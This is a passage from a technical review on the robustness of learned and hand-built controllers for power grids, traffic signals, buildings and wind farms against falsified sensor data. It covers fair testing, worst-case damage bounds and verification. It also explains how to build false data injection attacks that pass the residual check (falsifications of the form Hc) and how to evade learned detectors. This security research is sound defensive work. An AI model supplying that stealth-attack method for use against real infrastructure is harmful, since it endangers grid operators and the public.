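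Using more readings can also help a controller when some of them fail. The table gives average journey times in seconds from Li, Liu and colleagues' tests on one Hangzhou dataset. CoLight and MPLight are learned controllers. CoLight coordinates with neighbouring junctions, while MPLight and the max-pressure rule decide for each junction separately.

| Controller | Uniform noise | Half the sensors lost |
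|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 496 | 496 |
| Max-pressure rule | 356 | 1,187 |
| MPLight (learned) | 355 | 868 |
| CoLight (learned) | 971 | 625 |

Under noise, the rule and MPLight performed equally, and CoLight performed far worse. With half the sensors lost, CoLight did best of the three controllers that use live readings, and the rule did worst. That order held on all five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets. A lost sensor reports zero vehicles, so a rule that serves long queues gives that road no priority. CoLight uses data from neighbouring junctions, which may partly make up for the missing readings, though its training could also explain the difference.

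Reading fewer sensors is not enough to make a learned controller robust. When both controllers were given the same noise on one Jinan dataset, journeys took 506 seconds under MPLight, a learned controller, and 302 seconds under the rule-based one.

### Limits on actions

Chen and colleagues' comparison does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of limits, because only their MPC had the grid's limits built in. An engineer could also pass a neural network's commands through the same constraints before they reach the equipment, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Quick and colleagues gave their optimiser an even stronger guarantee, since false readings could at worst reduce output to that of turbines that do not steer.

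Some limits on controllers protect equipment by accident. Ge, Norouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks*, compared two hand-built controllers, a PI controller and an MPC, in a simulated five-room building. The attacker could shift one room's temperature reading by up to 5 degrees. The PI controller operated the centre room's valve 33 times without the attack and 980 times under it, while the MPC operated it 16 times without the attack and 15 times under it. Ge and colleagues attribute the MPC's result to its five-minute interval between decisions, during which the valves cannot change. A PI controller or a neural network with the same interval would also have avoided the extra valve operations.

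### The choice of rival

In the same building, which controller fared better depended on the measure of harm. The attacker was trying to wear out the heat pump. After three months of attack, the pump's estimated life had fallen from 15 years to 13.2 under the MPC and had not changed under the PI controller. The MPC still held temperatures better. Its mean squared error in the south room rose from 1.7 to 4.3, while the PI controller's rose from 5.1 to 6.1. A learned controller could therefore do better than the MPC but worse than the PI controller on heat-pump life, and the order could reverse for valve wear.

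Standard MPC also underrepresents how well hand-built control can withstand attack, because engineers have designed more resilient controllers. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (Tian, Sun and Qiao, 2023) studies attacks on a building that adjusts its power use to follow signals from the grid. The attacker kept the false temperatures within what a widely used set of fault-detection rules treats as normal. A resilient MPC, which plans for the worst falsification those rules would miss, cut the power-tracking error by more than 60% compared with standard MPC, without identifying or removing the false readings.

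That is close to the 61% gap between MPC and PPO in the microgrid under the worst attack on each. The figures show that changing the hand-built controller can matter about as much as replacing it with a neural network. But because the plants and measures differ, they don't establish that a resilient MPC would have matched PPO. The outlier-rejecting MPC-R didn't test this either, since it could not work as designed in that microgrid.

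Traffic research has a similar problem with weak baselines. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often compare learned signals with fixed timing. Real roads usually use actuated control, in which a rule extends or ends a green light as detectors register vehicles. Against a well-tuned actuated controller, the paper's learned controller cut average delay by 11–32%, depending on the traffic movement.

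In Saleh and colleagues' study, the learned controller's average wait was 86% shorter than under fixed timing. If it were only 11–32% shorter than under actuated control, an actuated controller at that junction would have had an average wait of about 6 to 8 seconds. This estimate is rough because the junctions and measures differ. Even random false queues raised the learned controller's wait to 9.8 seconds, which is longer than the estimate for an actuated controller with sound detectors but still far shorter than the 38.9 seconds under fixed timing.

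An actuated controller's detectors can also be attacked, and fixed timing is not entirely immune. Engineers calculate fixed schedules from measured traffic flows, and *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) shows how an attacker could falsify those measurements to build up queues across a network or on chosen lanes. False data that arrives after engineers have set the schedule doesn't change it, but earlier false data can affect every cycle.

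### Normal performance, repeated training and simulation

A controller that performs better under attack may also have performed better before it. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a learned controller strayed from its path by an average of 2.29 metres under random disturbances and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones. A hand-built controller strayed by 4.98 and 5.96 metres. The adversary altered the aircraft's aerodynamics, not its sensor data. The learned controller was more accurate in both tests, but both controllers' errors grew by about a fifth, so there is little sign that learning gave extra protection against an adversary.

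Percentages also bias the comparison, because a controller that already performs badly has less performance to lose. Tjhay and colleagues report some of their results as a share of performance without an attack, and a trained attacker reduced their grid agent to below 30% of that performance on all three of these measures. An operator also needs the original scores to interpret these figures.

The type of noise can change which controller is more robust, even when the two perform similarly on accurate data. On a network in Cologne with accurate readings, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded average journeys of 54.4 seconds with MPLight and 56.5 seconds with the max-pressure rule. Uniform noise lengthened journeys by 24% with MPLight and 29% with max-pressure, while Gaussian noise lengthened them by 24% with MPLight and 18% with max-pressure. Ahmed and colleagues, who found RL steadier than MPC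 under noise, suggest that a learned policy draws on many past measurements, so random errors average out. Averaging would not remove a persistent bias.

Chance variation in training is another reason to distrust small differences. Shereen and colleagues describe only one PPO controller and one A2C controller. In Saleh and colleagues' traffic study, the added delay ranged from about 5 to 10 seconds across similarly trained controllers, so a rule-based controller with 7 seconds of added delay would have done better than some of them and worse than others. Quick and colleagues warn that different training seeds would almost certainly change their results.

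All five comparisons took place in simulation. Li, Liu and colleagues also ran a learned signal controller for nine hours at a real junction, using roadside radars and a commercial signal controller, to test whether their software for repairing readings could work in real time. That test included no attack and no hand-built controller for comparison.

### A fair test

A test that could settle the disagreement would need to do the following:

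1. Give every controller the same plant and let the attacker falsify the same sensors. Put the same limits on all the controllers' actions, then repeat the test without limits to measure how much protection they provide.
2. Include the controller that operators use now, a rule that does not accumulate error, a resilient MPC, an ordinary learned controller and one with adversarial training. Spend similar effort on tuning each.
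3. Check that each controller can handle large real disturbances with accurate readings. Otherwise a controller may look robust because it barely responds to anything.
4. Use several budgets, including one small enough to pass the plant's data checks. At each budget, try constant biases in both directions, random noise and several trained attackers. Where a controller acts at random, also train attackers on a copy that takes its average action.
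5. Run every attack on every controller and score each controller by its worst result. If noise or an attack borrowed from another controller beats the tailored one, keep searching.
6. Train each learned controller at least ten times and report the spread.
7. Measure physical damage, equipment wear and how long the plant keeps running, as well as reward.
8. Repeat the most damaging attacks with real controllers and sensors connected to a simulated plant.

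The robotics study of demonstration-guided attacks shows why item 7 needs several measures. In one task, larger falsifications raised the safety cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264, but the total cost fell because the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. In a drone task, the controller's reward rose from 829 to 964 as its safety cost rose from 9 to 256, so the more dangerous attack would have seemed to improve performance if reward were the only measure.

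Two smaller experiments would narrow the disagreement. Chen and colleagues have released their simulator and attack code, so another group could train attackers against their MPC and apply the MPC's limits to their learned controllers. Researchers could also add the comparison missing from the microgrid study, a hand-built rule that does not accumulate error.

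## Whether the damage from false data can be bounded

Even a fair attack test shows only the damage caused by the attacks it included. A grid operator needs to know the most damage that any attack up to a given size could cause. For some hand-built controllers, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate this maximum. It is much harder to calculate for neural networks, and many of the guarantees proved for them assume accurate sensor readings.

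### The worst case in a simple loop

Let x be how far a voltage, temperature or flow is from its target. At each step the controller reads x + δ and corrects by k times the reading, so the next deviation is

x′ = x − k(x + δ) = (1 − k)x − kδ.

If the attacker can choose any δ between −ε and +ε at each step, the new deviation is at most |1 − k| times the old one plus kε. When k is between 0 and 2, |1 − k| is below 1, and an attack that starts with the plant on target can never push the deviation beyond

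kε / (1 − |1 − k|).

The table gives the results for ε = 0.1.

| Gain k | Deviation under a constant bias | Worst deviation under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

A constant bias always moves the plant by the size of the bias, as in the integral loops described earlier. With a gain of 1.5, however, the controller overshoots, and an attacker can exploit this by switching the sign of δ at every step. The deviation then grows from 0.15 to 0.225 to 0.263 and approaches 0.3, three times the size of the falsification. With accurate readings, gains of 0.5 and 1.5 both halve the deviation at every step, so an engineer who compared only their speed would see no difference.

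A very low gain only delays the damage from false readings, because this plant does not drift back to its target by itself. A low gain also slows the response to real disturbances. If a disturbance can add up to 0.05 at each step, the worst deviation is 0.6 with a gain of 0.1, 0.15 with a gain of 1 and 0.4 with a gain of 1.5.

The same method works for any stable linear loop. A single false reading of size 1 leaves the plant off by k after one step, k(1 − k) after two, k(1 − k)² after three, and so on. Adding up the absolute values of these errors gives k / (1 − |1 − k|), the factor in the formula above. The limit is exact because choosing the sign of each false reading so that all the errors add in the same direction reaches it.

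A limit on the damage can be easy to calculate and still be unacceptably large. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* that a standard linear controller, designed for the best average performance under random noise, can be arbitrarily fragile to small changes in the plant. They design linear controllers for a mix of random noise and worst-case disturbances, including disturbances to the measurements. The added robustness reduces normal performance, most of all in plants that are hard to control or whose state is hard to infer from the sensors. They limit only the attacker's average effort over time, so an attacker could concentrate it in one large burst. The loop above rules this out by limiting every reading separately.

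### Why neural networks are harder to bound

In the simple loop, k is the same for every reading. A neural network can respond gently near the target and sharply elsewhere, so a researcher has to check every state an attack could lead to. The usual stability tests for linear loops do not apply directly. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Onder and Wahby, 2025) notes that deciding whether the loop is stable is in general NP-hard, even with a network of one neuron. This means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the plant gets larger, though researchers can still verify many individual networks.

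One approach is to put a cap, called a Lipschitz constant, on the network's sensitivity to its readings. In the simple loop, a cap alone is not enough, because a network with a sensitivity of at most 1.5 might not respond to the reading at all or might push the plant the wrong way.

Suppose a researcher can also show that the correction is always between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reading. The next deviation is then at most 0.5 times the old one plus 1.5ε, which gives a limit of 3ε, or 0.3 for ε = 0.1, the same as for the rule with a gain of 1.5. If the network behaves like a rule with a gain of 1, the true worst case is only 0.1, so the proof overstates it threefold.

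#### Checking the loop as a whole

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, found a way to reduce this overstatement. They trained a small network with PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, and assumed an attacker who falsifies the pole's angle at every step indefinitely. Their method first assumes that the readings stay within some range. A verification program then calculates the largest outputs the network could produce anywhere in that range. Linear algebra gives the range of readings the plant could produce, given these outputs and the attacker's budget. If that range fits inside the assumed one, the readings can never leave the assumed range. Otherwise, the program widens the assumed range and tries again.

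The sensitivity method could certify the loop only for falsifications of up to 0.014 degrees. If the pole was allowed to lean by up to 0.7 degrees, the new method could certify it for falsifications 5.3 times as large, though still only about 0.074 degrees.

The experiment also shows why random testing cannot replace a proof. With falsifications of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random noise never moved the pole by more than about 0.073 degrees. An attack that Wang and colleagues calculated from the loop's equations moved it by 0.44 degrees, six times as far, because it pushed in time with the loop's natural swing. In long simulations, many networks that had earned a perfect score in training also became unstable eventually, even without an attack.

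*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts a method that finds every state from which a worst-case disturbance could drive the plant into failure. The standard version assumes that the controller knows the plant's true state. The paper removes this assumption by treating the error in the controller's estimate as another worst-case disturbance. This covers false data as long as the data cannot push the estimate outside the assumed error range.

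For a linear feedback rule, the bound on the damage can be calculated exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest value of each output and assume the worst combination within those limits, even if the network would never produce it. The guarantee is sound, but the method may fail to certify a safe controller. Their examples are a taxiing aircraft and a rover, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large power grid.

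#### Building the limit into the network

Researchers can also limit sensitivity through the network's structure. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use a network that scores each available action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. No score can change by more than the largest change in any one reading. Suppose the top two scores are 0.3 apart and the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. Each score can then change by at most 0.1, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.2 and the controller still takes the same action.

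Nie and colleagues tested the method on video games and simple control tasks. In the game RoadRunner, an ordinary network scored about 43,000 with accurate images and zero under attack. The new network scored 43,697 with accurate images and 40,905 under an attack of the same strength. For a falsification one-fifth that size, they could prove that 99.98% of the new network's actions would stay the same. In some of the control tasks, the new network performed slightly worse than an ordinary one when the readings were accurate.

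The method applies to controllers that choose from a list, such as a traffic signal or a battery with fixed charging levels. The proof covers individual decisions. It gives no limit on the damage when two options have nearly equal scores, as they did in Chen and colleagues' grid-switching agent.

Some certificates limit lost reward instead. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) gives a guaranteed minimum for a policy's expected performance when an attacker falsifies its readings within a set limit. Training the policy to avoid risk raised this minimum up to a point, but more caution then lowered it. An operator would still need a separate limit on voltage or temperature, because a policy with a high expected reward can occasionally let either reach a dangerous level.

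### Guarantees that assume accurate readings

Another approach is to correct the network's commands before they reach the equipment. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) first design a robust linear controller by conventional methods. This also gives them a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its target and works somewhat like stored energy. At each step, the system calculates which actions would shrink this measure fast enough even under the worst disturbance the design allows for. If the network outputs any other action, the system replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

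One of their test plants was a small microgrid with a storage device and a solar inverter. The table gives the total penalty, so lower is better. For the worst-case column, the researchers chose the most damaging disturbance for each controller separately.

| Controller | Ordinary disturbances | Worst-case disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.61 | unstable |
| PPO with corrected actions | 0.61 | 8.91 |
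| Adversarially trained network | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| Robust linear controller | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Robust MPC | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Correcting the actions kept the learned controller stable without reducing its normal performance. Under the worst disturbances, though, its penalty was nine times that of the robust linear controller. The guarantee is only that the plant will return to its target, so the plant can still move far from the target first. The adversarially trained network had no guarantee and did better in this test, but it became unstable on two of the other test plants.

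These disturbances acted on the plant, and the readings were accurate. False readings undermine the method because the set of permitted actions depends on the plant's measured state. In the simple loop, any correction between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true deviation at least halves it. If the true deviation is 0.05 and an attacker subtracts 0.1 from the reading, the reading becomes −0.05 and the system permits only corrections between −0.075 and −0.025. All of these corrections increase the true deviation, to between 0.075 and 0.125.

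Under attack, the simple loop is still guaranteed to stay within 0.3 of the target, the limit calculated earlier for corrections in this range, but it is no longer guaranteed to return to the target. Donti and colleagues do not calculate an equivalent limit for their plants, so an operator worried about false data would have to do so.

Newer methods rest on similar assumptions. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a network and its proof together. During training, the algorithm searches for states and disturbances that break the conditions of the proof, then adjusts the network to remove them. A separate program verifies the result. In their tests, the certified region of states was up to 78 times larger than with a more conventional method. The guarantee covers outside disturbances and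 errors in the plant model. An engineer might be able to treat a false reading as another outside input, but would then have to repeat the proof.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a neural network that imitates a model predictive controller (MPC). The engineer designs the MPC to tolerate a certain error in its actions and proves that the network stays within that error, so the network has the same safety and stability guarantees as the MPC. But this error is the difference between the two controllers' actions when both receive the same state. If that state is false, the network can do harm even when it imitates the MPC perfectly.

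A guarantee can also depend on how often attacks occur. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a safety filter that adjusts a learned controller's commands to keep the plant within its limits. The researchers certified 68 of 80 trained policies, and in new simulations none of them exceeded the allowed share of unsafe runs. In one drone task, however, making the drone 5% lighter than expected led to unsafe behaviour in 26% of runs, while two rival learned controllers had no unsafe runs. The certificate limits the share of unsafe runs when conditions vary at random in a known way. An attacker does not choose conditions at random, and these tests did not include false readings.

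### Resilient model predictive control

Guarantees for hand-built controllers also depend on assumptions about the attacker's actions. In Tian and colleagues' simulated building, a standard MPC with accurate readings missed its power target by 0.92 kW on average. False readings from two temperature sensors raised this error to 9.76 kW, and the resilient MPC reduced it to 2.64 kW under the same attack. A more detailed simulation of the building gave similar errors, 9.18 kW for the standard MPC and 2.71 kW for the resilient one.

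The resilient MPC chooses the action that does best under the worst attack it considers. Tian and colleagues first considered planning for the worst reading that the building's fault checks would miss, but found this too cautious to be practical. Instead, they planned for the worst expected error within a range of likely false readings around the true ones. This limits the average error, but an unlucky or unusual attack could exceed that limit. The limit also depends on the engineer choosing the right range. In tests with stronger attacks, the error stayed below about 3 kW. The calculation took about 6 seconds on average, and the controller has 30 seconds between decisions.

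*Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* proves stability against falsifications of any size. The controller handles small falsifications by planning to stay well inside the plant's limits. When a reading is too far from the forecast, the controller ignores it and carries out commands it planned earlier. It stores enough of these commands to outlast nearly any run of large falsifications.

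The weakness is that the researchers calculate the length of such a run by assuming each reading has the same fixed chance of being attacked, independently of the others. If there is a 20% chance of a large falsification at each step, then by their formula the chance of six in a row within 100 steps is about 0.5%. This is below their 1% cut-off, so the controller would store six commands. But a real attacker can falsify seven readings in a row. Once the stored commands run out, the algorithm goes back to using the current reading even if it is false.

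The proof also shows only that the deviation stays in proportion to the disturbances and small falsifications, and the constant of proportionality could be large. An operator who needs voltage to stay within 5% of nominal would have to calculate this constant for the particular plant.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training offers no such proof, but it can work well in tests. For example, the grid controller that Chung and Zhang trained under attack had no voltage violations in 50 simulated days. They started the attacks only after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, and then used them about half the time, because strong attacks early in training had made it unstable.

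This record does not bound the damage. Even if the 50 days were independent random samples, seeing no bad days would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% of days. Chung and Zhang also created the days by scaling only three basic patterns of electricity demand up or down by as much as 20%, so an attacker could wait for a day unlike any of those tested.

The controller may also have been helped by inputs that the attacker could not alter. Besides the voltages, it read the batteries' charge and the previous settings of the grid's equipment. Broda-Milian's retrained battery controller came to rely on the clock in this way. If this controller did something similar, an attacker who could falsify the equipment settings might undo much of the benefit. The controller also switched equipment more often under some attacks, averaging 8.7 operations per hour under the weaker attack and 6.2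 under the stronger one. Extra switching wears out equipment even when the voltage stays within its limits.

#### The wind-farm experiment

Quick and colleagues tested adversarial training more thoroughly by letting the attackers learn as well. Their controllers steer wind turbines' wakes, the slower air behind each turbine. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind pushes its wake to one side. The front turbine loses some power, but the one behind can gain more.

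The simulated wind farm had two turbines in a row, seven rotor diameters apart, in a steady wind of 6–7 m/s. Every ten seconds, the learned controller adjusted each turbine's angle based on the current and ten previous readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. The attacker knew the true values and could falsify the wind speed by up to 4 m/s (more than half its true value), the wind direction by up to 10 degrees, the turbine angles by up to 20 degrees and the power by up to 0.5 MW. The attacker had to build up each falsification gradually, taking at least 100 seconds to reach the maximum.

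Quick and colleagues trained one controller with ordinary sensor noise and constant biases, and compared three kinds of adversarial training for the others. In the first, the "Arms Race", they trained an attacker against the latest controller, then trained the next controller against only that attacker, and repeated this for several rounds. In the second, each controller faced attackers chosen at random from all the earlier rounds. In the third, the controller and attacker trained at the same time.

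The final comparison tested the best controllers against the strongest attackers from each method. The controller trained with ordinary noise produced up to 39% less power than turbines that do not steer, and another learned controller lost up to 32%. The best Arms Race controller still gained 7.9% in its worst case.

The 39% loss probably understates the harm. In one attack on that controller, the attacker made the rear turbine appear to produce no power. This and the other false readings made the controller call for angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. Against the same attacker, the Arms Race controller produced almost 16% more power than turbines that do not steer.

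The 7.9% gain is the worst result against a few selected attackers, averaged over five wind conditions, so it is not a guaranteed minimum either. During the Arms Race, the attackers consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, and few controllers did well against a wide range of attackers. Quick and colleagues picked the successful controller, which came from the seventh round, because it had the best average result against all the Arms Race attackers.

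More rounds of training did not reliably help. The controller from the sixth round had effectively lost the ability to handle ordinary noise, and the one from the ninth could no longer operate well with accurate readings. Training against all the earlier attackers gave better normal performance for most rounds, but it too led to forgetting after the eighth. The attackers also lost some of their ability, and later ones from both methods did less damage to the hand-built controller than the first.

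If training had converged, so that new rounds no longer produced stronger attackers, the worst case found in the last round might at least be a reasonable estimate of the true worst case. The Arms Race and the method that uses all the earlier attackers had not converged by the end of the experiment. Training both sides at once seemed to converge, but with the attacker dominating the controller. Quick and colleagues think that probably none of the three methods would ever converge.

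### Limits that do not depend on the readings

The attacks in the wind-farm study could do only limited damage to the hand-built controller, which used a wake model to calculate the best angles for the turbines. Several attacks reduced its output almost to that of turbines that do not steer, but they could not do much worse because they falsified only the data that went into the wake model. The turbines still measured their angles from the true wind direction. Quick and colleagues acknowledge that if the attacker could falsify this direction too, the turbines might turn all the way round.

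The damage may not be bounded as tightly as they suggest, because an angle calculated for the wrong wind could still reduce the front turbine's power without helping the rear one. But the general idea is sound, and it does not require a hand-built controller. They point out that real turbines usually have safety limits that prevent extreme angles. Such limits would also constrain a learned controller, though the study did not test one with them.

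Limits on actions are useful because they hold whatever the controller does. In the solar inverter example, full absorption lowers the street's voltage by 0.02 p.u. If full injection raises it by the same amount, the settled voltage stays within 0.02 p.u. of what it would be without the inverter, however an attacker falsifies the readings. The operator doesn't need to analyse the controller to rely on this bound. But the same limit means the inverter can correct a real voltage problem by at most 0.02 p.u. The effects also add up if an attacker misleads many inverters on the same street.

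A limit on how fast an action can change is weaker. In the simple loop, a controller that can correct by at most 0.02 per step needs at least ten steps to push the plant 0.2 off target. This gives an operator time to notice, but the deviation can keep growing if nobody does.

Switching to a simple backup rule also helps only if something detects the attack and triggers the switch, and if the backup either does not depend on the same false readings or has an acceptable worst case of its own. A backup PID loop that reads the falsified sensor would still follow a constant bias. A fixed setting would ignore the false data but leave real disturbances uncorrected until someone restored the sensor.

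## Whether learned detection and control move the attack surface

Switching to a backup controller requires a way to detect false readings. Grid operators have long tested whether their readings fit a model of the grid, but an attacker who knows the model can craft false readings that fit it exactly. Detectors trained on data catch some of the false readings that this test misses. They also give attackers new targets, such as the training data, so learning could shrink, move or enlarge the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can influence a system).

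### The residual check

A transmission grid has more meters than the operator strictly needs, and a program called a state estimator uses the surplus to find errors. Write x for the grid's state, usually the voltage angles at its buses, which determine how power flows between them, and z for the meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a simplified linear model known as the DC model:

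z = Hx + e.

The matrix H, set by the grid's layout and line impedances, gives each meter's reading for any state, and e is the meters' ordinary error. The estimator finds x̂, the state that best fits the readings, and then computes the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those expected for x̂. If the residual's length exceeds a threshold, the operator gets an alarm. Engineers set the threshold so that unfalsified readings trigger an alarm with a small chosen probability, such as 1%.

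Suppose an attacker adds a falsification of the form a = Hc. The readings become H(x + c) + e, exactly what the meters would report if the true state were x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. The attack therefore sets off the alarm exactly as often as honest readings do, and lowering the threshold only adds false alarms.

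For a small example, take two unknown angles. Two meters report the angles and a third reports their difference, so H has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). To raise the first angle by 0.1, the attacker chooses c = (0.1, 0), which gives a = (0.1, 0, 0.1). With true angles of 0.3 and 0.1, perfect meters and equal weight on each, the results are:

| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated angles | Length of residual |
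|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.300, 0.100 | 0 |
| Meter 1 falsified | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.367, 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Meters 1 and 3 falsified | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.400, 0.100 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.05 would catch an attacker who falsifies one meter. If the attacker also falsifies the second meter to match, the residual disappears and the first angle moves further.

Liu and colleagues prove that with m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct such an attack. In the example, that is any two meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer than that formula gives. On a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, ten were enough in most cases to shift one state variable by a chosen amount.

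The attacker also needs to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something odd in the resulting estimate. An automatic controller that acts on the estimate lacks that safeguard.

### Does keeping the grid model secret help?

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers with different levels of knowledge about a simulated 14-bus grid. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large, inconsistent changes. Only attackers with complete knowledge reduced the residual to the level of ordinary meter noise.

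Real grids follow nonlinear AC equations, so an attack designed on the DC model usually leaves some residual. In a second simulation, which used the AC equations, an attacker with the DC model had to know at least about half of the grid's layout before the residual check stopped raising alarms. An attacker with the exact AC model moved one estimated angle by 4 degrees without raising an alarm. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, likewise conclude that readings consistent with the AC equations can pass residual tests, and they produced such readings with a method that learns from data.

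Attackers may not need the operator's copy of the model. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) studies "blind" attacks, in which the attacker uses sensor readings to estimate which combinations are consistent. Keeping the model secret still makes the attack harder, but it offers less protection against an attacker who has recorded the grid's readings for months.

### What learned detectors add

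The residual check tests whether one set of readings is consistent, so readings that describe an unlikely state can still pass it. Angles of 0.4 and 0.1 are perfectly consistent in the example, but a detector trained on past operation could flag them if the grid has never been in that state at the present level of demand.

*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (Wang, Tindemans and colleagues, 2020) describes an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of readings badly, and a large error raises the alarm. Because the network learns from normal operation, the operator does not need a large collection of recorded attacks.

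Other detectors use the grid's layout. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network whose connections follow the power lines, so it relates each reading to those at neighbouring buses. On three test grids it improved on the best existing detectors by 3–4% in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that adding constraints from the layout separated attacks from normal readings better than learning from data alone. Learned detectors evidently still benefit from the physics used in the older check.

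Hoque and colleagues give the clearest evidence of what learned patterns add to detection. They simulated slowly growing attacks that satisfied the AC equations, and compared two tests on the estimated state. One test predicted each new estimate from the recent trend and summed the prediction errors. The other learned which angles and voltages normally vary together, and measured how far each new estimate departed from that pattern. The table gives the share of attacks each test detected.

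| Growth of the attack (degrees per step) | Trend test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

A slow attack evades the trend test because the predicted trend adjusts to it. The pattern test depends on how large the falsification has become, regardless of its speed. On the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest attacks, but those runs ended after only 40 steps, when the attacks had moved the angle by less than one degree. An attacker who falsifies data from several buses together could stay closer to the normal pattern.

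A detector also needs data in which the attack leaves a trace. In another test, Hoque and colleagues gave a detector the residuals and simulated network traffic, and it flagged stealthy attacks 6% of the time, no more often than normal readings. They conclude that detectability depends on what the detector observes, not on the model. The low detection rate was inevitable, since a stealthy attack by definition does not change the residual. A similar detector given the meter readings themselves had an F1 score of 0.97.

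The same point holds for real control traffic. A detector that read only message headers caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of attacks that replayed old ones, but only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because headers do not contain the values.

### What false alarms cost

The graph-based detector in Fahim and colleagues' frequency controller caught over 92% of attacks on critical buses of a 486-bus grid model when the attacker falsified 5% of the data. At 10%, detection averaged 91% across their results, with false alarms on 16% of normal readings. The attacks that were hardest to detect raised some readings and lowered others. When these attacks targeted critical buses and falsified 10% of the data, the detector caught 88% of them, with false alarms on 24% of normal readings.

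An operator who checks the readings once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 14 false alarms a day. The average rates in Fahim and colleagues' 5% tests, about 10% and 14%, would produce about 148 and 206.

Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a grid suffers one hour-long attack a year and a detector checks its readings once a minute. If the detector catches 92% of falsified readings and has a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 55 real alarms and over 5,000 false ones that year, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

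The operator could wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would produce a false run of three only about once every two years. But an evening of unusual demand lasts much longer than three minutes, so false alarms tend to come together, and waiting also gives the attacker more time.

Published detection rates may also be too high. Hoque and colleagues cut recordings of attacks and normal operation into half-second windows. Their detector scored 0.96 when they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets. When they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, it averaged 0.88, and it scored 0.80 on the final quarter of the data. Shuffling puts near-copies of the test windows into the training set. It raised scores most for a neural network that took five windows at a time as input, which scored 0.99 with shuffling and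 0.87 without.

### Evading a trained detector

A learned detector classifies readings as normal or suspicious, and an attacker can search for harmful readings that it classifies as normal. Hoque and colleagues ran such a search against the detector that had scored 0.97, allowing only falsifications that also passed the residual check, and its score fell to 0.33. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. Retraining it on examples that included successful evasions raised this to 53%.

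This search used the attack probability the detector assigned to each attempt. An attacker outside the control room would not normally learn even whether an attempt had set off an alarm, so the figures apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

Research on water treatment has produced conflicting results. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reports that small, deliberate changes to the data greatly reduced the accuracy of detectors based on recurrent neural networks in two water-system testbeds, SWaT and WADI. SWaT also has a rule checker that verifies fixed relations among 11 sensors and 20 actuators, so an attacker there must also evade this hand-built defence.

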